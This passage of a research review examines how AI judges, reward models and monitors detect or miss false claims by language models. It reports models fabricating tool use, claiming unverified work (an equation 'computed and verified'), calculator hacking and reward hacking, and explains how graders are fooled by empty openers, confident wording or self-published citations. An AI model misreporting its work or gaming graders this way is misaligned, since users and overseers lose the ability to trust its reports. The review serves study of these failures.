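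When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own verdicts, it typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. These reviews corrected 28 of its 106 errors. Warning it about authority bias before it judged corrected 62, but the developer has to know which bias to expect.

Adding references can lower an answer's score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) added real references on the general topic to the end of a model's answers, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called them unnecessary and marked the answers down. A list at the end doesn't support any particular claim, whereas "according to a 2025 study" appears to. Such support is easy to invent. To test judges for authority bias, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) had a model make up book references from a random surname, year and page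 number, much as o1-preview made up its brownie links.

A full test would combine true and false claims with real and invented citations. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) did this with seven models, but tested their own answers rather than their grading. Both kinds of citation increased hallucination. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim, so citations can impair a model's judgement even when the claim is true.

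### Facts the judge doesn't know

Recent models have probably seen the misconceptions in TruthfulQA many times. A judge without search has much less to go on with an obscure claim, such as a statistic about Fulbright scholarships. Suppose it knows the right answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy on pairs is then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2}.$$

If a judge knows which answer is true in a fraction $k = 0.6$ of cases and guesses between the true and false answers in the rest, its accuracy is 80%. If an invented citation makes it choose the false answer in every case it doesn't know, its accuracy falls to 60%, and the false answer wins 40% of the time instead of 20%.

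Few direct tests seem to sort questions by whether the judge has the relevant knowledge. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports earlier findings that judges overlook misinformation and prefer eloquent answers to more accurate ones. These findings don't separate lack of knowledge from bias, since a judge with that knowledge might still prefer the eloquent answer.

### Empty answers that pass

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges can fail even when they have the correct answer and only need to compare a response with it. They gave each judge a question, the correct answer and a response with no content, such as a blank space, a punctuation mark or a stock phrase announcing a solution. The judge had to say whether the response matched the correct answer.

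GPT-4o accepted such responses 15% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 67%, averaged over ten responses and five sets of questions. Some cases were much worse than these averages, with Claude 4 Sonnet accepting a blank space as the answer to 58% of the problems in MATH. These judges are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better.

Hiding the question from the judge cut Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's acceptance rate from 88% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH, but only from 62% to 50% on open-ended reasoning questions. When it can see the question, the judge may solve the problem itself and then compare its own answer, instead of the policy's, to the reference. Having the judge reason at length and taking a majority vote of five verdicts was unreliable. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the acceptance rate on GSM8K from 13% to 88%.

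### "I ran the tests and all 12 passed"

Judges need different evidence to check a claim about the policy's own actions. Suppose a policy submits code with the reply "I ran the tests and all 12 passed". The table shows what three judges can conclude in four cases. The first judge sees only the reply, the second runs the 12 tests on the submitted code, and the third has the trajectory log.

| What happened | Reply only | Runs the tests | Has the log |
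|---|---|---|---|
| The policy ran the tests and all 12 passed | Can't tell | All 12 pass | Finds the run and its output |
| The policy never ran them, but the code works | Can't tell | All 12 pass, so it misses the false claim | Finds no run |
| The policy ran them and two failed | Can't tell | Two fail | Finds the two failures |
| All 12 passed, then a later edit broke the code | Can't tell | Two fail | Finds the passing run and has to notice the edit |

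The first judge's $\Delta$ is zero unless it can work out from the code whether the tests would pass.

The second judge checks whether the code works but not who ran the tests, so it fully rewards a fabricated action in the second case. The third judge catches that fabrication but can be misled by the last case, where the claim is literally true but out of date. A judge with both kinds of evidence could handle all four cases if it used both.

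Researchers have been giving reward models tools for several years. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li et al., 2023) describes a reward model that could call a search engine or run code before it scored a response. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng et al., 2025) combines a reward model trained on human preferences with separate checks of factual accuracy and instruction following. Such checks can catch a wrong date or a broken program. The second case in the table requires checking what the policy did, and far fewer tests cover that.

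### Judges with the log

Mohammadi also gave the 14-billion-parameter judge every step of each run, the written procedure, and an instruction to check each step. The judge flagged all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. The instruction mattered, since $\Delta$ on these faults fell from 1 to 0.69 in a later rerun where the judge still saw every step but had to report a fault only if the reply gave a reason to.

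The log made hardly any difference to how well the judge detected false claims in the reply itself. In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly and the program added one invented sentence to its reply. The judge's $\Delta$ was 0.18 with the log and 0.16 without it. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no subscription appeared in the log. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and reported no fault with 92% confidence. Of the four invented sentences, it caught an apology involving a voucher in all eight runs that included it, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs.

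The judge seems to have checked the steps against the procedure but not the reply against the steps. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) partly addresses this by instructing the judge to trace specific data, such as prices and dates, back to an actual retrieval. A similar check for actions would look for the tool call behind "I ran the tests". Mohammadi didn't test a separate check of the reply, and the result rests on four sentences and one fairly small model.

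Larger judges also have trouble detecting false claims. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, on successful customer-service runs and on runs where the agent told the user a task was complete but the database showed otherwise. Advani measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one, so 50% is chance. The highest score for any combination of judge and prompt was 64%, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when the agent's closing message was removed. It scored 63% when given the full task specification, so missing information doesn't fully explain the failure.

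Advani's comparison of false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't finish the task, matters more for training. A judge asked whether the task was complete should rate the two alike, which would give 50%. The judges rated the false success as the more likely failure only 18% to 30% of the time, so they systematically favored agents that claimed to have succeeded. As a training reward, such a judge would satisfy the condition $b > h$ and rarely apply a penalty.

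Results were more encouraging in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), where the judge could generally identify false claims of success from the agent's tool calls. In one case, the agent told a user that a flight booking was complete without verifying the confirmation page. The judge had explicit correctness criteria, which may have helped, although Advani's checklist prompt brought little or no improvement.

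*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing reward models on fabricated actions. In its benchmark, a grader chooses between two complete trajectories. One category covers tasks where the available tools are missing or irrelevant. In that category, claiming to have used a tool without calling it is a critical failure. Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly in 76% of these pairs, GPT-5 in 70% and the best dedicated reward model in 69%. The category also includes unnecessary tool calls and excessive refusals, so these figures aren't detection rates for fabricated actions. Judges often preferred an agent that made pointless tool calls to one that answered directly, which would reward a policy for making such calls.

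Tests of this kind are still few, and tests of claims about possessions or experiences, such as o3's laptop, seem to be missing altogether.

### Checking the log with a program

A program can do some of this checking more reliably than a judge. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, wrote a validator that checks which tools an agent called, with which inputs, and whether the values in its answer came from the right calls. The simulated tools, except for a shared calendar, always returned the same output for the same input, so the validator could recompute most of the correct results.

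Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, ran no tool at all in 94% of 306 tasks. Three methods scored the same 306 answers:

- The validator accepted 5.6%.
- A majority vote of three language models accepted 29.4%.
- Simple text matching accepted 63.4%.

The last two methods compared answers with stored references that described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") but didn't give the result, so an answer with an invented temperature could fit the reference.

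Three human annotators with the same references did no better. They agreed closely with one another, but their majority verdict differed from the validator's on 18 of the 85 answers both scored. Gurram checked these 18 against the recomputed tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none. In eight of them, the agent had run no tool and described a plausible result. So agreement between graders is weak evidence of accuracy when they all lack the same information.

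Gurram attributes most of the fabrication to the test software, which ended the task before a tool call could run if the model wrote the call and a final answer together. The figures don't measure how often these models fabricate in general.

Code can also prepare evidence for a language model judge. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a program records which files appeared in an agent's context, and Claude Opus 4.8 compares that record with the agent's report. The judge then only has to decide whether the agent claimed to have fully read files it never opened. This division of work seems sensible because language models are good at interpreting vague claims and programs are good at counting files.

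### When the log is wrong

A log records what the tools returned, but that output may be misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) kept the results of tool calls fixed and changed only their wording. When the wording was misleading, the judges accepted false answers that they rejected when it was clear. In a control, the judges had verified facts and were asked directly whether the answers were correct. They then rejected all the selected false answers about a result's scope or completeness.

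Some tools report actions that didn't happen. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) found a clinical benchmark in which a tool reports that it has written to a record but is designed to change nothing. The benchmark's grader accepts this message as evidence of success. An agent that repeats such a message is making an honest error, and a grader that relies on logs would make the same one. Running the tool again or inspecting the database would expose the problem, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that developers seldom rerun tools independently to check their results.

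### From a fixed test to a training run

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem of empty answers when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, mostly stock opening phrases, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them. But on 500 ordinary responses, the same judge agreed closely with human graders, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

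Both results can be true because a fixed test samples the outputs models usually produce, while training searches for the ones that score well. Suppose a policy writes an empty opener once in 100,000 attempts. A test with 2,500 responses has about a 2.5% chance of containing one, but a training run with 300,000 attempts has about a 95% chance.

Training can then make the rare output common. On a problem that the policy can't solve, a real attempt scores 0 and the empty opener scores 1 if the judge accepts it. With $\beta = 0.05$, the formula for the ideal trained policy multiplies the odds of the opener against a failed attempt by $e^{20}$, or about 490 million, so odds of 1 to 100,000 become roughly 4,900 to 1. Real training stops short of this, but even a tiny fraction of that factor would change the policy's behaviour. Wang and colleagues make the general point that strong optimisation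 moves a policy towards outputs that were rare in the grader's own training data, where its scores are least reliable.

Developers can repair a weakness once they know about it. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 model-written solutions, labelled them as wrong answers and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses on average, and it agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. But the fix covers one known type of exploit, and training a policy against the new judge may expose another.

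Detectors that rely on wording are especially easy to game. Advani trained a simple classifier on word patterns. When it could flag one run in ten, it caught 72% of false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the verdicts of both the classifier and the judges in roughly 20–25% of cases. A policy rewarded for avoiding the words a detector looks for could learn to avoid them without becoming more honest.

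A grader can also miss faults when nobody has optimised against it, because real faults differ from the ones used to test it. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 runs in which a program had made the agent stop early. When a language model controlled the agent, a rule-based checker found 13 runs with the same type of fault, but the judge flagged only six of them. In the other seven, the agent looked up the order, did nothing more and sent a reply that read as though it had resolved the case.

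## Records from deployment and from training incidents

In late 2025, GPT-5.1 Thinking gave some ChatGPT users answers that seemed to rest on a web search when the model had only done some arithmetic. It had used its browser tool as a calculator and then acted as if it had searched, a behaviour OpenAI calls *calculator hacking*. Unlike o3, which had made up its laptop entirely, GPT-5.1 did call a tool, so its trajectory log would contain a browser call, but it misrepresented the purpose of that call.

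### A search that was only a sum

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes calculator hacking, a behaviour seen in a released model, as a form of reward hacking, so OpenAI evidently thinks that training rewarded it. OpenAI had made the more general point in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

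A simple reward could produce this behavior. Suppose a developer wants the model to consult the web more often and adds a bonus of 0.1 whenever the log contains a browser call. The model gets the bonus whether it uses the browser to look up a train timetable or to add 2 and 2. But the search returns pages that the model has to read and perhaps cite, which takes tokens and creates chances for error, while the sum returns a single number. If the reward penalizes length or errors, the sum scores higher. This example shows how a grader with access to the log can still reward a false impression if it checks only that a call exists. The example is hypothetical, though, and the label "reward hacking" doesn't identify the actual fault in OpenAI's training.

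OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses a different name for the behaviour, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that avoiding citations was part of the pattern, which would fit the illustration, since a sum has no source to cite.

Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in its studies of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports that 7.7% of GPT-5.1's responses in real traffic were deceptive, compared with 1.6% of GPT-5.2's. The card doesn't divide the 7.7% by category, and GPT-5.1 had another new behaviour that OpenAI lists as deceptive, asking users for needless confirmations.

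### Counting deception in real conversations

These percentages come from monitors that read the chain of thought. For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran one on responses from o3 and a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model, using a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. OpenAI also tested it on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, where an estimated 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive (its *precision*) and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones (its *recall*).

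If those two figures also hold in real traffic, the true rate follows from the flagged rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{flagged rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

The corrected rates are 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5, so the correction looks negligible. It could be larger, because precision falls when deception is rarer than in the set used to measure it, and OpenAI doesn't report how common deception was in the internal set. If only 40% of the flags on o3 were correct, its true rate would be about 2.3%.

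The comparison between the two models is more reliable. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest responses from either model, the corrected rates are 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5, a larger improvement than the raw figures show. The raw figures would instead overstate the improvement if GPT-5's chain of thought revealed less than o3's, since the monitor would then miss more of GPT-5's deception. That seems not to have happened, because in tests that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026, GPT-5's chain of thought was on average more informative to a monitor than o3's.

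The monitor counts more than false claims as deception. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, where the model decided not to cite sources even though its instructions required it. In many of those cases, it had no relevant source to cite. Leaving out a citation may break a rule, but it doesn't assert anything false. OpenAI also says the totals combine fairly minor deception with more concerning kinds.

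The fall from o3 to GPT-5 came after OpenAI trained GPT-5 with rewards for admitting when it couldn't do a task. OpenAI also changed much else between the two models, so traffic data can't show that this training caused the fall.

The rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 come from A/B tests, in which some users receive a new model before its general release. OpenAI also ran both models on tests meant to provoke deception, and the newer model didn't always do better on those.

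| Setting | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Prompts like those that had led to deception before | 11.8% | 5.4% |
| Question about a missing image, strict answer format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Question about a missing image, looser format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Browsing tool that returns only errors | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |

A model can do better on average across all traffic and worse on these tests, because rare situations have little effect on the average. If one message in a thousand asked about a missing image, a rise from 34% to 89% on those messages would add only about 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate.

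OpenAI found that strict instructions caused part of the increase. If a prompt demands only an integer, a model can't follow it and also report that the image is missing, and GPT-5.2 tended to follow the format. The rate also rose by 20 percentage points when the format was looser, so strict instructions can't explain the whole increase. On some coding tasks, the instructions didn't match the files, and GPT-5.2 tended to write the entire codebase from scratch. OpenAI calls this arguably benign because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. So the 25.6% figure probably overstates how often GPT-5.2 made false claims about its code.

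### Replaying old conversations with a new model

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI can estimate the rates that traffic monitoring measures before people start using a model. The researchers sample ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then grades the reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. For the deceptive kinds, it also reads the new model's chain of thought. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers check after release by running the same graders on real traffic.

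The method was applied to about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Seven of the categories concern false or misleading claims. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | What it covers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Information presented as true that the chain of thought indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
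| Misrepresented completion | Claiming to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating what a tool returned, or inventing results from one | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | Using the browser for arithmetic as if searching | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
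| Real-world experiences | Claiming physical experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Background work | Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

o3's MacBook would fall under real-world experiences. GPT-5.4 still made claims of that kind in March 2026, in about one reply in 2,900. False statements about tools were more common, at about one reply in 480. At that average rate, someone who sent ten messages a day would receive seven or eight of them in a year, though a person who never asks for anything involving tools would presumably see fewer.

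The category names don't reliably show what the model knew. A fabricated fact counts only if the chain of thought contradicts it, so this category comes closest to counting lies. "Lying about tools" has no such condition, so it could include a model that misread a tool's output of 42 milliseconds and reported 4.2.

GPT-5.4 was less honest than GPT-5.2 on some measures, with rates of lying about tools and of calculator hacking both more than three times as high. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it concluded from an early version of the simulation that very significant increases in misaligned behaviour were unlikely, especially in the most concerning categories. The absolute rate is low, and OpenAI may not regard a rise to 207 in 100,000 as very significant, but a user who relies on the model's account of its searches might.

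The seven rates for GPT-5.2 add up to 0.9%, so at most 0.9% of replies fell into any of the categories, compared with the 1.6% that OpenAI had reported for the same model in December. OpenAI used different traffic samples and categories for the two figures, which probably explains much of the gap. Rates from different documents therefore aren't safely comparable, even when they come from OpenAI and concern the same model.

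### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that the median forecast across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted the rise in false claims about tools almost exactly, but they underestimated calculator hacking by a factor of 21. In five of the seven categories above, GPT-5.2's rate would have been a better forecast than theirs. They had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this naive forecast over all 20 categories, which also include disallowed content such as harassment, but the results didn't support it. Simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and large changes are what developers most need to know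 about before a release.

The researchers disclose that they revised their forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before looking at the results. They later found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the naive forecast look much worse than it was. Correcting the error weakened the case for their own method.

To find out where the large errors came from, they also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use. Write $r(A \to B)$ for the simulated rate when model $A$ answers conversations that users had with model $B$, and $r(A)$ for model $A$'s rate in real traffic. Then

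$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}.$$

On the right, the fraction with denominator $r(5.4)$ measures how much the simulation differs from the real product when the conversations come from the same period. The other measures the effect of using conversations with an older model. That effect never exceeded a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation itself must account for at least an eightfold error in calculator hacking.

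GPT-5.4 did far less calculator hacking in OpenAI's test environment than in ChatGPT, even on the same kinds of request. Williams and colleagues suspect that most mismatches like this arose because their software for generating replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since addressed. Tools are harder to reproduce, since a web search today won't return what it returned last month. In the audits described earlier, an outside auditor usually knows less about the product's tools than OpenAI does, so a false claim that depends on those tools may never appear.

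For agents, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools, giving it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated trajectory and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model had none of these resources, the figure was 11.6%.

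### Limits of the traffic data

Models rarely mistake real conversations for tests, which gives these conversations one clear advantage over audits. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but nearly all of those from standard evaluations. A model may be more or less honest when it recognises a test, so a rate measured in tests may not carry over to ordinary use.

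The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes business accounts, the Codex coding agent, API use and every conversation with an attached file, so the ChatGPT figures would miss any case where a model falsely claims to have read an attached report.

In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between successive models, although the reverse was true for the categories that changed most. OpenAI also changed its instructions to the models during these periods, so it isn't clear how much of the variation came from users. Given this weekly variation, a modest difference between two releases is weak evidence that training made a model more or less honest.

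OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit on about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 to look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and found none. They calculated that a new behaviour at a rate of 2.9 in 100,000 would almost certainly appear at least ten times in a sample of that size, but they assumed that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears that often. Their evidence for the audit's sensitivity is a test done after the fact on one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit would have caught in a simulation of GPT-5.1.

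Outsiders can run a rougher version with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models each write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do worse about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

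Outsiders usually can't read the chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on the deceptive and other misaligned categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. This is encouraging for independent auditing, but only OpenAI could run the test, because checking the estimates requires the real rates.

### An equation that nobody had computed

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 and conceal uncertainty 10% less often. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulation.

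The absence of calculator hacking offers limited reassurance because the simulation had earlier undercounted it by a factor of 21. If it still did, a model that hacked the calculator as often as GPT-5.4 would produce only about 1.7 cases per 100,000 simulated replies, and a sample of that size would contain none about 18% of the time. OpenAI has since changed the simulation, but when it compared simulated GPT-5.5 replies with real traffic, several of the errors were still too large to be noise.

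The predicted improvements are also uncertain. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and didn't adjust for testing several categories. With nine categories and no real changes, about one would count as significant by chance. OpenAI says it isn't very concerned about the predicted increases, since fabricated facts are very rare overall and its grader for them has lower precision. Both points are fair, but fabricated facts were GPT-5.4's most common type of false claim, and an imprecise grader makes it harder to tell whether a new model invents more of them.

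OpenAI also could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its methods too much since making them. A forecast is useful as a public commitment only if someone later compares it with what happened.

OpenAI also monitors how its own staff use its models for coding and research. It mainly compares how often the models take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5. Overstating confidence or success usually receives a lower severity rating, so the comparison is of little use for measuring false reports. OpenAI does report seeing the model fabricate research results. It suspects that the model's greater persistence at the highest reasoning effort is part of the cause, though it says such behaviour remains rare.

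In one case OpenAI describes, GPT-5.6 Sol edited an internal research draft to say that an equation "had been computed and verified". According to the monitor's summary, the model knew this was false. When someone challenged the claim, the model examined the script and found that it assigned the known target value directly instead of computing it from the integral.

A grader could easily pass this work. The script's output would match the expected value, and it would match again if the grader reran the script. The trajectory log might also contain a successful run. To detect the problem, the grader would have to read the script and notice that the answer was already in it. The earlier example of a policy claiming that "all 12 passed" is simpler because the log shows whether the tests ran. In this case, the code could run exactly as reported without verifying anything.

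Citations have the same weakness. A grader that only checks whether a cited page exists and contains the claim will catch o1-preview's brownie links. But an agent that can publish on the web could post its own answer on a new page and cite that page. The citation would pass this check but add no evidence, because the page's only source would be the agent's answer. The grader would also need to check who wrote the page and whether it existed before the agent started the task.

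The evidence that the equation was a lie is fairly strong, because the monitor reads the chain of thought and concluded that the model knew it hadn't done the computation. But OpenAI published only a summary by another model, so readers can't check it against the original reasoning. The summary suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol learned how the script worked only after the challenge. It may therefore have known that it hadn't verified the equation without knowing that the script couldn't have verified it.

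When challenged, o3 defended its false prime number with a story about a clipboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the script and reported what was wrong. One exchange isn't enough to conclude that newer models generally do this, particularly since OpenAI chose which incidents to publish. The company published three summaries from its monitor, and only the one of this exchange is mainly about a false claim.

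## Training with rewards that check facts

Several teams have trained models using graders that look for evidence before scoring a reply. Most of these graders adapt a procedure first built to test finished models, and that procedure determines which false claims the training can discourage.

### From a reply to a score

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, describe a version that two of the experiments below use. It has four steps.

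1. A language model goes through the reply one sentence at a time and writes out each claim that someone could check, replacing pronouns with names. It skips advice, opinions and fiction.
2. A program enters each claim into Google and collects up to ten results.
3. A language model decides whether the results support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
4. A formula turns the labels into a score, such as the share of claims that the results support.

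VeriScore's first step, extracting the claims to check, would probably skip o3's claim to own a MacBook, so the claim would neither gain nor lose reward. Annotators criticised an older method for extracting personal experiences that nobody can look up, such as "My grandpa assembled a TV", and VeriScore is designed to leave such content out.

The third step leaves many claims undecided. When people labelled 320 claims from model responses, they judged that the search results supported 55%, contradicted only 2.8% and didn't settle about 42%. Some of the undecided claims were too vague to check, such as one about a systematic review that didn't say which review. VeriScore counts both undecided and contradicted claims as unsupported.

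Designing a training reward involves the same choice. Suppose a reply makes ten claims, each with those odds and independent of the others. The chance that no claim is contradicted is about 75%, but the chance that all ten are supported is only 0.25%. A reward that required support for every claim would therefore give nearly every such reply a zero, and GRPO provides no training signal when all the replies in a group have the same score.

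### Nine true claims and one false one

The formula in the fourth step matters just as much. Suppose the grader correctly labels every claim in two replies, one with nine true claims and one false claim, and the other with only two claims, both true.

| Rule | Nine true, one false | Two true |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, the share of claims that are true | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Number of true claims | 9 | 2 |
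| Binary: 1 if no claim is false, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

Precision and the binary rule both give the higher score to the reply with less information. Counting true claims favors the longer reply, but that reply would score 9 with or without its false claim. A policy can therefore raise its expected score by adding any guess that has some chance of being true.

The binary rule also gives nine true claims the same score as two. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, a reply with ten claims earns the reward about 60% of the time and a reply with two earns it about 90%, so the easiest way for a model to raise its score is to make fewer claims.

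### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a faster version of VeriScore to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a variant of GRPO. If a reply makes $T$ claims and the search results support $F$ of them, its reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{better than the reference reply}].$$

The first term is roughly precision. The second rewards detail, because a single correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the reply better than one from the untrained model. This guards against replies that are detailed and accurate but about the wrong subject. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

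The table shows averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the reply to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
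| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone didn't shorten the replies here, and the extra 1 in the denominator may be why. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it gives the nine-and-one reply $9/11 \approx 0.82$ and the two-claim reply $2/3 \approx 0.67$, which reverses their order. More generally, adding a claim that has probability $p$ of being supported raises the expected first term when

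$$p > \frac{F}{T+1}.$$

After two supported claims, adding another raises the expected reward only if it is more than 67% likely to be supported, and after nine the threshold is 90%. Under plain precision, another claim can lower the score of a reply with no errors but can't raise it. Plain precision seemed to reduce detail at an earlier stage of the same project, when the researchers fine-tuned the model on whichever of ten sampled replies had the highest precision. The number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

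Rewarding precision alone made replies less relevant, and GPT-4o preferred the untrained model's replies more than half the time. Adding the detail term made this worse, because the policy padded its replies with true but general statements. Adding the relevance term fixed the problem. The paper's main model omits the detail term ($\lambda = 0$) and uses only precision and relevance.

The gain in precision is large, but a typical reply from that model still makes about 11 unsupported claims. The reward and the final measurement both came from VeriScore, though different models did the labelling, and no people checked the results. Since undecided claims count as unsupported, some of the gain could come from the model favouring facts that are easy to find online.

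The grader scored only the answer, not the chain of thought. In a sample about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model gives the hospital's address and adds that it should be correct because "I've verified it before", although it had no search tool. The address appears in the answer, where the grader can check it, but the claim of having verified it appears only in the chain of thought. The model could have learned to make such claims from the fine-tuning examples, so this sample doesn't show that the reward caused them.

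### All or nothing

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested the binary rule on two Qwen3 models. Their checker, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole reply with up to eight retrieved passages. The reward is 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The table compares this reward with two others for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's replies in ordinary chat.

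| Reward | Unsupported claims, long replies | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Judge of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training with the judge of overall quality, which had no documents to consult, made long replies slightly less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

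Much of the improvement on short questions comes from the model declining to answer. "I don't know" earns the full reward because nothing contradicts it, and the trained model gave that answer to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions.

In long replies, the model mostly dropped claims that the evidence didn't support. Its biographies went from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This result depends on the penalty for drifting from the reference model. When the researchers varied the penalty's weight $\beta$, replies became short and uninformative at 0.001 but not at 0.003. The nine-and-one example suggests this happens because the binary rule doesn't reward detail, so only the drift penalty preserves it. The right value probably varies between models, since the main 8-billion-parameter run used 0.001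 without losing quality. The researchers also stopped training when any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

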